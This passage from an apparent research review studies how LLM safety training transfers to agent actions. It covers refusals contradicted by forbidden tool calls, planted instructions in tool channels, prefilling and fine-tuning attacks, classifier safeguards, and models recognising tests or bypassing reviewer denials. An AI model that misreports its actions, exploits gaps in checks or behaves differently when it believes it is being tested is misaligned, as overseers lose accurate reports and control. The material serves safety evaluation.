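A run is tool-call-safe if the model attempts no forbidden call. It is text-safe if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the personal details that the researchers planted in the data. The benchmark is named after the case it calls GAP, in which a run is text-safe but not tool-call-safe. A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero even if it attempts forbidden calls, so a rate of zero doesn't mean that a model is safe.

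In one of the pharmaceutical cases, an assistant with access to a clinical trial's records was pressed for data it was not supposed to retrieve. It called one tool that queries clinical data and another that exports documents, both with forbidden settings, so the run failed the tool-call test. It then replied, "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols", which wrongly suggested that it had protected the patients' data. The reply passed the text test, so the run counted as divergent.

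The table gives the percentage of harmful runs that were tool-call-safe under each system prompt. The swing is the difference between a model's best and worst figures. The last column gives the percentage of runs that were divergent under the safety-reinforced prompt.

| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Swing (points) | Divergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 | 1 |
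| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 | 4 |

Under the safety-reinforced prompt, 219 of about 4,500 runs (just under 5%) were divergent, including at least one from every model. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of the divergent runs and two in the other 52. Legal scenarios accounted for 108 of the divergent runs, perhaps because mentions of privilege and confidentiality readily prompt a refusal in words.

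The rate is higher when measured as a share of refusals. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message in 266 runs, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. For Claude, the share was 7.2%. With the safety-reinforced prompt, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. A refusal in words is therefore good evidence that some models did not attempt a forbidden call, but it is nearly worthless as evidence for others.

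Divergence is still less common than runs in which both the actions and the words are unsafe. Under the neutral prompt, 21% of GPT-5.2's runs were divergent, while in 46% the model made a forbidden call and then included the planted personal details in its reply.

### How the system prompt changes tool calls

The safety-reinforced prompt raised the tool-call-safe rate by 15 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model, mostly by stopping models from using tools at all. GPT-5.2 made no tool calls in 22% of runs under the neutral prompt and in 67% under the safety-reinforced one. Among runs with at least one call, its tool-call-safe rate rose only from 11% to 15%.

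Cartagena and Teixeira make a similar point about Claude, which made no tool calls in 74% of its neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgment. This doesn't follow, because a model that refuses a harmful request has no reason to call a tool, and excluding runs without calls therefore excludes most successful refusals. It would be more useful to compare how often Claude uses tools on legitimate requests, but the results for those requests count only forbidden calls, of which Claude made none in 648 runs.

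DeepSeek is the exception to the general pattern because it had its safest result under the prompt that encouraged tool use. It made fewer tool calls of every kind under that prompt, and nobody has explained why.

A safety instruction doesn't help in every setting. In *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026), hardening the system prompt barely changed how often models used tools for an unsafe purpose (64.6% before and 67.3% after). The program around the model may also matter. In *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one agent framework and 48.6% in another, although with 120 test cases, chance could explain a difference of that size.

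### Plain requests and other limits of GAP

Cartagena and Teixeira count two of their seven scenario types as baseline requests without jailbreak techniques, although their list of scenarios describes only one that way. The rest use devices such as false claims of authority or invented emergencies. The published rates pool all seven types, so they don't show how often the models made forbidden calls when someone simply asked. Someone could calculate that from the scored data, which are public. For now, the direct requests in BrowserART and *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* are better evidence of how models respond to plain requests.

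In 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests, models made tool calls that the benchmark classed as forbidden. DeepSeek's rate was 14.2%, and no other model's exceeded 4.5%. DeepSeek's failures on harmful requests may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to call too many tools.

GAP also doesn't test its requests without tools. It shows that a model with tools can say one thing and do another, but not how much having tools reduces the model's refusals.

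The mock tools returned all their data regardless of the request, required no login and had no real consequences. Models might behave more safely or less safely with real systems. The scorer identified refusals by matching phrases, and it counted the clinical-trial reply as a refusal even though that reply mentions a policy without plainly declining. When GPT-5.2 rechecked a sample, it agreed with the scorer 97.1% of the time. The phrase matching was stricter in 135 of the 140 disagreements, so the published number of divergent cases is more likely to be too low than too high.

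A more serious problem for interpretation is that the scorer reads only the first message after the last tool call. It therefore gives the same "divergent" label to a model that intended to deceive the user from the start and to one that retrieves a patient's record, sees what it contains and then declines to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some of the 219 cases may be late refusals of the second kind, but reply that the query itself is the violation. That is reasonable for a hospital, but as evidence about training, a late refusal suggests that the model applied its caution to disclosure and not to retrieval, which is a narrower fault than ignoring its own refusal.

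Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that text and tool calls diverge because they come from partly separate decision processes, and that safety training mainly reached the one for text. Their own results limit this explanation. Adding a few sentences to the system prompt changed tool calls by as much as 42 points, so whatever controls tool calls responds strongly to safety instructions.

Some failures also occurred after the model had recognised the problem. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was an attempt at manipulation and that it should not comply. It then requested four production credentials, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. A keyword classifier, whose error rate is unknown, labelled 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs as cases where the model recognised the problem and still acted unsafely.

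### Identical text in different channels

When researchers turn a chat request into an agent task, they nearly always change some words, and a single word can change the refusal rate by tens of points. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, avoided this by keeping the harmful text byte-for-byte identical. They wrote 98 cases, each with a harmful instruction and a made-up justification for it. One version of each case put this text in the user's message, and the other put it in a tool's description or output. Because the harmful text and the user's underlying task were the same in both versions, any difference in how the model treats them can't be due to vocabulary.

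The settings can still differ in more than the channel, because the version with the text in a tool needs tools that a chat doesn't. Syed and Yasaei therefore added a condition with the instruction in the user's message and the same tools available. They scored both conditions by whether the model made the harmful call. When the tools were present but there was no harmful text, the models never made that call.

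They tested ten open models. They classed five as general and five as agent-native, meaning that the developer advertises tool use as a main goal of post-training. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which models carried out the harmful instruction.

| Models | User's message, no tools | User's message, tools available | Tool description or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-native | 24.3 | 52.5 | 40.9 |
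| General | 54.0 | 77.7 | 41.9 |

Without the extra condition, which makes tools available in chat too, the two groups appear to respond in opposite ways. Agent-native models complied 16.5 points more when the instruction came through a tool than in plain chat, while general models complied 12.2 points less. When tools were available in both settings, both groups complied less through the tool channel, agent-native models by 11.6 points and general models by 35.8. The gap between the groups shrank from 28.8 points to 24.2.

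The correction changed the results for individual models more than it changed the averages. Qwen3 Next 80B first appeared 25.5 points more vulnerable through tools, but after the correction it was 42.2 points less vulnerable. This reversed because the model carried out 16.0% of the instructions in plain chat but 83.7% of the same instructions when tools were available. Only GPT-OSS 120B was clearly more vulnerable through the tool channel after the correction, by 10.5 points.

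Syed and Yasaei interpret the 24.2-point gap as a difference in trust, with agent-native models discounting instructions in tool descriptions less than general models do. The table suggests another reading. Both groups carried out almost the same share of instructions from the tool channel, about 41% and 42%, but agent-native models complied much less often when the instructions came from the user. It seems that the agent-native models had better defences against harmful users and that those defences did little or nothing against the same text in a tool.

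The size of the gap is also less certain than the paper's statistics indicate. Scores among the five agent-native models range from +10.5 to −42.2, and two of them score like general models. Syed and Yasaei acknowledge that comparing group averages would mean little with only ten models, so they rely on a regression that pools information across models and cases. When they allowed each model its own channel effect, the estimate's confidence interval should have widened considerably, but it stayed the same width, which suggests that the interval understates the uncertainty.

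Having tools available has a large effect in both groups, at 28 points for agent-native models and 24 for general ones. This seems to conflict with BrowserART, where dummy tools alone made little difference. One reason may be that Syed and Yasaei used a language model to judge the chats without tools, and it tended to miss successes, which would exaggerate the rise. Another may be that their instructions included excuses, while the BrowserART requests were openly harmful.

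Models also carried out instructions more often when they appeared in tool descriptions than in tool outputs. The rates were 53.3% and 6.7% for agent-native models, and 46.0% and 16.7% for general models. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data. This comparison is less well controlled than the main one because it uses different sets of cases, 50 for descriptions and 24 for outputs, but the difference is large and appears in nine of the ten models.

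A low compliance rate in this study can mean that the model refused the planted instruction, or that it carried on with the user's task without treating the text as something to act on. Models probably learned to ignore stray instructions in documents for reasons that have little to do with harm. The matched design isolates the effect of the channel very well, but that effect combines safety training with general habits about whose instructions to follow.

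### The same requests in other languages

Translating a request is an older way to test how far safety training reaches. It comes closer than most methods to replacing every word while keeping the meaning. Developers collect most of their safety examples in English and a few other languages, so mismatched generalisation predicts that models will refuse less often in the rest.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests refusal in 23 languages. The models refused harmful requests less often in languages with less available text. They still answered harmless requests in those languages, so a general breakdown does not explain the decline. Harmful requests could also still be distinguished from harmless ones using the models' activations, which suggests that the models represented the harm but did not refuse.

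A lower refusal rate doesn't always mean more harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares the same requests in English and six other languages and separates genuine refusals from failed replies. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, genuine refusals made up 70.1% of the harmless replies in English and between 23.3% and 60.8% in the other languages. Yet the rate of harmful answers also fell, from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in the four languages with the fewest resources.

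The small models often didn't understand the requests. They could identify the goal of 99.2% of the requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in those four languages. When they did understand, they gave harmful answers about as often as they did to the English versions (71.0% and 67.9%). When they didn't, the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. Counting every harmless reply as a refusal would therefore make these models look safer in those languages, when they had often failed to understand the request. Larger models understood far more, so this problem should shrink as models improve.

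Unfamiliar languages don't seem to provoke many refusals by themselves. *HealMed* (2026) tests medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of the open-ended questions, with the highest rate, 2.00%, in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. So when a model refuses fewer harmful requests in a particular language, a general change in its willingness to answer is unlikely to be the cause, at least for models of this quality.

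### Competing explanations for the lost refusals

These experiments are strong evidence that safety training did not give models a general disposition to refuse harmful requests wherever they appear, but much weaker evidence about what it did instead. A model that refuses a request in chat but carries it out as an agent may fail to recognise the harm in the new setting. It may recognise the harm but give more weight to an instruction to use its tools. Or it may be about as cautious at each step as it is in chat, and fail because it has to be cautious at many steps.

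Each explanation has some support. The gains from safety-reinforced prompts suggest that models are often able to refuse but don't, although those prompts also state rules that the neutral version leaves out. Claude's reasoning about the credentials fits the second explanation better than the first. The BrowserART agents that apologised and then clicked fit the third. Telling the three explanations apart would require, at a minimum, refusal rates for each step and a version of each task without the instruction to use tools.

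Even a complete set of such tests would leave the role of safety training uncertain, because none of these studies compared the aligned models with their base models or had the developers' training data. Developers may have trained some models on harmful agent tasks and others only on chats, which could explain much of the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2. Researchers can settle the role of training more directly by training their own models to behave differently in different contexts.

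## What deployed systems show: the model and the safeguards around it

Many of the refusal rates above come from commercial products, in which the model is only one of several parts that can decline a request. The developer's system prompt may tell the model to decline. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into allowed and disallowed, may block the request or cut off the answer. The product may also send the request to a different model, which then declines it. These refusals can look alike to the user. A reason code can help identify the source, as it did in *RefusalBench*, but a product may not return one.

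### Why a refusal doesn't reveal its source

Suppose a classifier would block 90 of 100 harmful requests, the model alone would refuse 80, and 75 requests are in both groups. The product then declines 95 (90 + 80 − 75). The total would be the same if the classifier blocked 95 and the model refused none, so the total alone can't show whether the model refuses anything.

Switching the classifier off would lower refusals from 95 to 80. This drop of 15 understates the classifier's contribution, since the classifier alone would block 90. Replacing the model with one that never refuses would lower the total by only 5, which likewise understates the model's contribution. Both drops are small because each part backs up the other, and backup components inside a network make removal tests misleading in the same way.

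Different comparisons isolate different sources.

| Possible source | What the user may see | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | An ordinary reply that declines | Classifiers off and no system prompt |
| System prompt | An ordinary reply that declines | Same request with and without the prompt |
| Classifier | A blocked or interrupted answer, perhaps with a reason code | Same weights with the classifier on and off |
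| Switch to another model | Another model's reply, perhaps with a notice | Same request sent directly to each model |
| Account restrictions | Any of the above | Same request from accounts with different permissions |

Outsiders can make some of these comparisons through a developer's programming interface (API), but usually only the developer can turn off the classifiers. Even the first comparison isolates the effect of the weights, not of safety training, because pretraining shaped the weights too. To isolate the effect of safety training, the developer needs a version of the model without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a "helpful-only" version, which the company used in some biology tests. Even without its harmlessness safeguards, this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the tasks.

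### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released two models with the same weights, Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When one of these classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason.

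Anthropic tested both versions on its usual safety requests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and on longer simulated conversations. It also tested Fable 5 with a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer app. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Mythos 5, no system prompt | Fable 5, no system prompt | Fable 5, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | 97.09 | 96.94 | 98.51 |
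| Refusals of benign requests | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Appropriate conduct in conversations about suicide and self-harm | 54 | 58 | 96 |
| Appropriate conduct in child safety conversations | 89 | 88 | 96 |

The classifiers made no measurable difference to any of these figures. They probably don't cover most of the policy areas, and the model may already have refused the requests they do cover. The system prompt cut the share of harmful replies from about 3.1% to 1.5% and raised refusals of benign requests from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

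The system prompt had a much larger effect on conversations about self-harm, where the score rose from 58% without it to 96% with it. That difference is too large to be explained by the margins of error, which were 14 points either way without the prompt and 6 with it. Anthropic had updated the prompt before release to correct specific faults, such as suggesting substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute, and it intends to address them in training later. Someone who tested only the consumer app would have credited the model with caution that came largely from the system prompt. A system prompt doesn't always help. In the child safety conversations, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaved appropriately 92% of the time without the prompt and 85% with it.

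In cybersecurity, the classifiers provide most of the protection. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5 gained full control of the program for more than half of them, so safety training had not stopped the model from doing this work. Anthropic presumably didn't want it to, since the vetted partners use Mythos 5 to find and fix such flaws. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model might help a user for many turns before the product stopped it.

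These classifiers could also distort the word tests described earlier. 10a Labs, which tested them for Anthropic, reported that they detected a broader operational pattern as well as risky keywords. A researcher who sent Fable 5 requests with alarming words added might be measuring the classifiers' sensitivity to those words and attributing it to the model.

The model and its safeguards are also less separate than they appear in the table of sources. The first stage of the cybersecurity safeguard is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. If the probe finds something suspicious, a second language model helps decide whether to block the conversation. The refusal then depends on information inside the first model, even though that model itself hasn't refused.

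In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. That holds for the weights, but the system card describes the overall behaviour of Fable 5 as a product as generally a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. Anthropic reported results only for Mythos 5 when it tested how the model behaves as an agent, because testing Fable 5 would "conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response".

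Safeguards can also change without a new model. Two days after publishing the system card, Anthropic revised it because the behavior of one of Fable 5's safeguards had changed. Reports of a product's refusal rate should therefore include the date and the route of access as well as the model name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards.

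### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, calls the model's alignment "the primary lever" against harmful behaviour that the model itself initiates, with monitoring as an additional layer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI defends against misuse by people. The company trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on conversations, reviews suspicious accounts and reserves some capabilities for vetted users.

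The classifiers work in two stages. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's activations and can pause an answer midway while a separate check runs. OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same requests. In the hypothetical example above, 5 requests in 100 get past both the model and the classifiers. If their errors were independent, only 2 would get past both (10% of 20%).

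OpenAI tests the model and the whole product separately, which helps, but the results below aren't directly comparable because they come from different requests and different scoring. Without the other safeguards, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe biology requests, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With safeguards on, the testing organisation SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. The gap between Astra's two results therefore isn't evidence about how the classifiers affect safety.

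A product's behaviour can vary greatly under one model name, depending on the user's access. Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted security teams, raised Astra's completion rate for creating proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 5% to 90%. Much of the difference may come from the classifiers, which OpenAI configures to restrict vetted users less, although the model's own refusals are also adjustable. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. A refusal under this setting requires both the training and the account's high-risk status, so two people could send identical text and get different answers, both resulting from safety training.

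### Models that recognise a test

Even with every other safeguard turned off, a model may behave safely because the prompt looks like an evaluation, which would make the result a poor guide to ordinary use. This could also affect the wording studies. Phrases like "without getting caught" may raise refusal rates because they are alarming, but they may also reveal that a request comes from a test set. Rewriting the requests, as Golchin and Wetter did, would remove both signals at once.

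Most of the evidence about test recognition is observational. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, using simulated tools. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced this awareness, the reduction was 57%, so voiced awareness doesn't explain Astra's better record here. This check misses awareness that a model doesn't put into words, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always verbalise it.

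Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, drew a more cautious conclusion from its own trial of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because across its tests Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

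Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated software projects outside the challenge. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be harmed, the result is weaker evidence of danger in real use. The institute doesn't yet know how much this suspicion affected Astra's actions and is running further experiments.

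To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, a researcher has to change that recognition while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this by steering Mythos 5 (altering its activations as it runs) to reduce its awareness of being graded. In coding tasks, this changed how the model communicated. This is reasonable evidence that awareness of grading affects behaviour, though steering can disturb other things too, and the result doesn't show that refusals would change. Anthropic also used steering and fine-tuning to address how realistic its tests seemed to the model. It cites the results as one reason it thinks test recognition probably didn't undermine its overall conclusions, but it expects the problem to matter more in future models.

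### Whether training can make actions safe

If so much of a product's safety comes from outside the model, developers might do better to check models' actions instead of training models to act safely, as Li and Zhao roughly argue. A model can learn from examples to recognise harmful text, such as a slur or a recipe for a weapon, but whether an action is harmful often depends on permission. Deleting a user's account is fine if the person in charge asked for it and seriously harmful if they didn't, yet the command is the same in both cases.

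In their notation, A is the authority the user granted and auth(a) is the authority that action a exercises. The action exceeds the user's grant when auth(a) is not contained in A. It also matters whether the instruction came from the user or from someone who planted it in a document. Li and Zhao claim that neither fact is in the text the model reads, and that training on inputs and outputs can therefore teach it only surface features that happen to accompany unauthorised actions. They add that scoring a model on whether it refuses or complies can't reveal this failure, because a model that completes a harmless task with far more access than it needs still gets a full score.

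They cite three earlier studies as support. In one, a model that developers had trained to resist planted instructions carried out an account deletion disguised as a software test in 78% of attacks, while the same model without the extra training refused. Such defences also made agents fail at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% without them. In another study, leading models with no such defences used only the access they needed in fewer than 15% of ordinary requests.

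Li and Zhao conclude that a separate program should keep a record of what the user has permitted, check each proposed action against it, and then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar case from computer security. It requires such a check before every security-relevant action, and a safety argument that holds whichever model is used.

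The case for outside checks is good, but the claim that weights can't make actions safe is too strong. In the account deletion example, the model without the extra training refused, and nothing outside its weights made it refuse. The example shows that a model can have judgment about actions and that one kind of training can damage it.

The text does sometimes state what the user has authorized. In the hacking simulation, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A model can evidently use a statement of its permissions if it gets one. The higher rate when permissions were unclear supports Li and Zhao. But an outside check would have the same difficulty, because it also needs to know what the user permitted. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem.

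OpenAI's comparisons of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol are the best evidence in these developers' documents that training changes a model's actions. The table gives the percentage of runs with unwanted behaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's denial | 5 | 0 |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4 | 0 |
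| Caused harm in a simulated workplace, no written policy on confirmation | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Caused harm in a simulated workplace, with the policy | 8.0 | 3.0 |

OpenAI ran the first three tests without its production safeguards. It built the first two after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have trained on them. In the workplace tests, adding a policy on when to ask for approval more than halved Sol's rate. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, which suggests that Astra had already learned much of the policy in training. The GAP benchmark also found that written safety rules can change a model's tool calls considerably, but in the workplace tests the difference between Astra and Sol remained without such rules.

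These are OpenAI's own tests, and Astra may have recognised some of them. OpenAI warns that the zeros don't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. The attacks in the UK institute's simulation show that it doesn't always respect limits even in tests.

The first row also shows why outside checks and training complement each other. The automatic reviewer, an outside check, blocks a command and tells the model not to try anything similar. Sol usually respected the denial. In most of the 5% of runs where it didn't, it retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of all runs it exploited a gap in a badly configured reviewer. The model's inclinations would matter less if nobody could bypass the check, but real checks have gaps, so it helps if the model doesn't look for them.

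Sol and Astra differ in their pretraining data and capabilities as well as in their safety training, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from safety training. To measure this, OpenAI would have to run the same tests on one model before and after that training. These differences hardly affect the reply to Li and Zhao, whose claim is about what weights can do at all.

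## Token-by-token comparison of models before and after safety training

The most direct way to see what safety training changed is to compare the model before and after training. Only the developer can do this for most commercial products, but Meta, Google and others have published both base and aligned versions of some open models. Researchers can give both versions the same text and compare their predictions for each token of the answer.

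### Measuring the difference at one token

At each position in an answer, both models assign a probability to every token v in the vocabulary. The per-token KL divergence between them is

KL_t = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<t) · ln[ π_aligned(v | x, y_<t) / π_base(v | x, y_<t) ]

Here x is the request and y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. The sum grows as the aligned model puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. With natural logarithms, the sum is in nats.

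Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, one leading towards refusal and the other towards compliance. At the first position, the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.05. The divergence is 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.05) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.95), or about 2.7 nats. At a later position, the two probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50, and the divergence is about 0.0008 nats. By this measure, training changed the first prediction more than 3,000 times as much as the later one.

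A small divergence can still matter if it recurs at every token. Suppose that partway through a harmful answer, the aligned model has a 2% chance of stopping to refuse at each token, while the base model has a 0.1% chance. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats per token, but over 100 tokens the aligned model stops to refuse in about 87% of answers and the base model in about 10%. Because low divergence late in an answer doesn't prove that training had no effect there, researchers also have to start the model on a harmful answer and see how it continues.

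### The evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues did both in 2024, mainly with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. These models are now old, but the experiments shaped most later work.

The aligned versions usually began their refusals with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found the same pattern with a different set of requests. When Llama-2-7B-Chat refused, its first token was always "I", and 96% of the refusals began "I cannot fulfill".

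Qi and colleagues then started the base models' answers with such openings and let the models continue, a technique called prefilling. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for two of the five openings they tried.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Across the five openings, the Llama base model's rate ranged from 2.1% to 16.4%. In ordinary text, a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. A developer could therefore make a model look nearly safe by changing only how its answers begin. These results don't establish whether safety training works this way.

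Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions, then measured the divergence between the aligned and base models at each token of those answers. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. The choice of text matters because the value at position 20 compares what the two models would write after 19 tokens of a harmful answer, which the aligned model almost never produces by itself.

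The researchers also had the aligned models continue from the first tokens of these harmful answers. The rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came within the first five tokens, and the rate rose more slowly after that. Even after 40 tokens, over 40% of the model's answers were not harmful, although some of those may have been incoherent rather than cautious.

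Fine-tuning on harmful examples, which weakens safety training, also changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for six steps, these tokens had the highest loss because the aligned model assigned them the lowest probabilities. They also produced the largest gradients, which determine how the weights change. The rate of harmful answers rose to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

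If a model's safety depends largely on the first few tokens of its answers, limiting how much fine-tuning changes its predictions for those tokens should help preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested this by repeating the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. After training on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The penalty also helped when the training data was harmless. Training Llama to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% without the penalty and to 3.2% with it, while the quality of its summaries was nearly the same.

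This is strong evidence that the opening tokens control whether these models refuse, but weaker evidence that the penalty preserved safety beyond those tokens. The models wrote their own openings in this test, so a model that still opened with a refusal would pass even if it had become more dangerous after other openings.

### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues next tried to make the training affect later tokens in the answer. They wrote 256 recovery examples, each containing a harmful request and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came right after the request, and half the time it abruptly followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples together with ordinary instructions. The ordinary instructions got 80% of the weight and kept the model useful.

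The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after. In the suffix tests, an automated search finds a string of text that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. The sampling tests change how randomly the program picks each token, which sometimes produces an answer without the usual refusal opening.

| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
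| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the training affected them. The model's win rate against a reference model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

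The first three rows closely match what the model practised, so the other four are better evidence of whether it learned something general. The rates in those four rows fell too, which supports the claim that several kinds of failure share a cause. But nearly a fifth of the suffix attacks still succeeded. Fine-tuning on harmful data could also still undo the model's safety, though in several cases less completely than before.

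### Why training would concentrate at the start

Qi and colleagues argue that RLHF rarely corrects what a model writes after a harmful opening, because the model seldom produces one. If a partly trained model begins a harmful answer only once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 10,000 samples contains about ten harmful openings, and only those ten can train the model on what to write next. That number falls as the model improves. They add that supervised fine-tuning leaves the same gap, because people who write example answers don't normally begin to explain a crime and then refuse mid-sentence.

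Gu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is also a cause, because it restricts training to the first few tokens to keep the model useful. The RLHF objective gives little support for this argument. The penalty is an average over the model's own answers, so a changed prediction that is used in only one of every 1,000 answers adds about a thousandth as much to the penalty as one used in every answer.

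The RLHF objective would produce deep safety if training reached its exact optimum, because the earlier formula for the odds of refusing also holds partway through an answer. With the same numbers as before, a reward gap in favour of refusing at that point would raise the chance of doing so from 1% to more than 99%. Real training falls far short of this because it rarely samples answers that begin to comply and then refuse. Recovery examples help by supplying such answers.

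DPO's training data include complete harmful answers as the rejected half of each pair, so rare sampling can't explain why its results are shallow. But DPO works on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Cutting the probability of the first harmful token from 0.5 to 0.0005 makes the whole answer 1,000 times less likely and leaves every later prediction unchanged. Once the preferred answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one, the training signal fades, so further training changes little else.

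### Explanations from the size of the gradients

Two more recent papers look for the cause in how much each token contributes to the change in the weights. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a property of base models called autoregressive consistency. A model has this property on a set of texts if the probability it gives the actual next token approaches 1 as each text goes on. Formally, for any ε > 0, each text has a position t_c after which that probability is always above 1 − ε. The paper assumes that this holds for the answers used in safety training, whether refusals or harmful answers.

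The argument then has four steps:

1. A model turns scores for each token into probabilities. When one token already has a probability near 1, small changes in the scores barely affect the probabilities. The squared size of this sensitivity is below 2ε.
2. If the scores change at no more than a rate C as the weights change, the gradient of any prediction after t_c is smaller than C√(2ε).
3. Later tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient in supervised fine-tuning or DPO.
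4. Over a fixed number of small training steps, predictions after t_c stay close to those of the base model.

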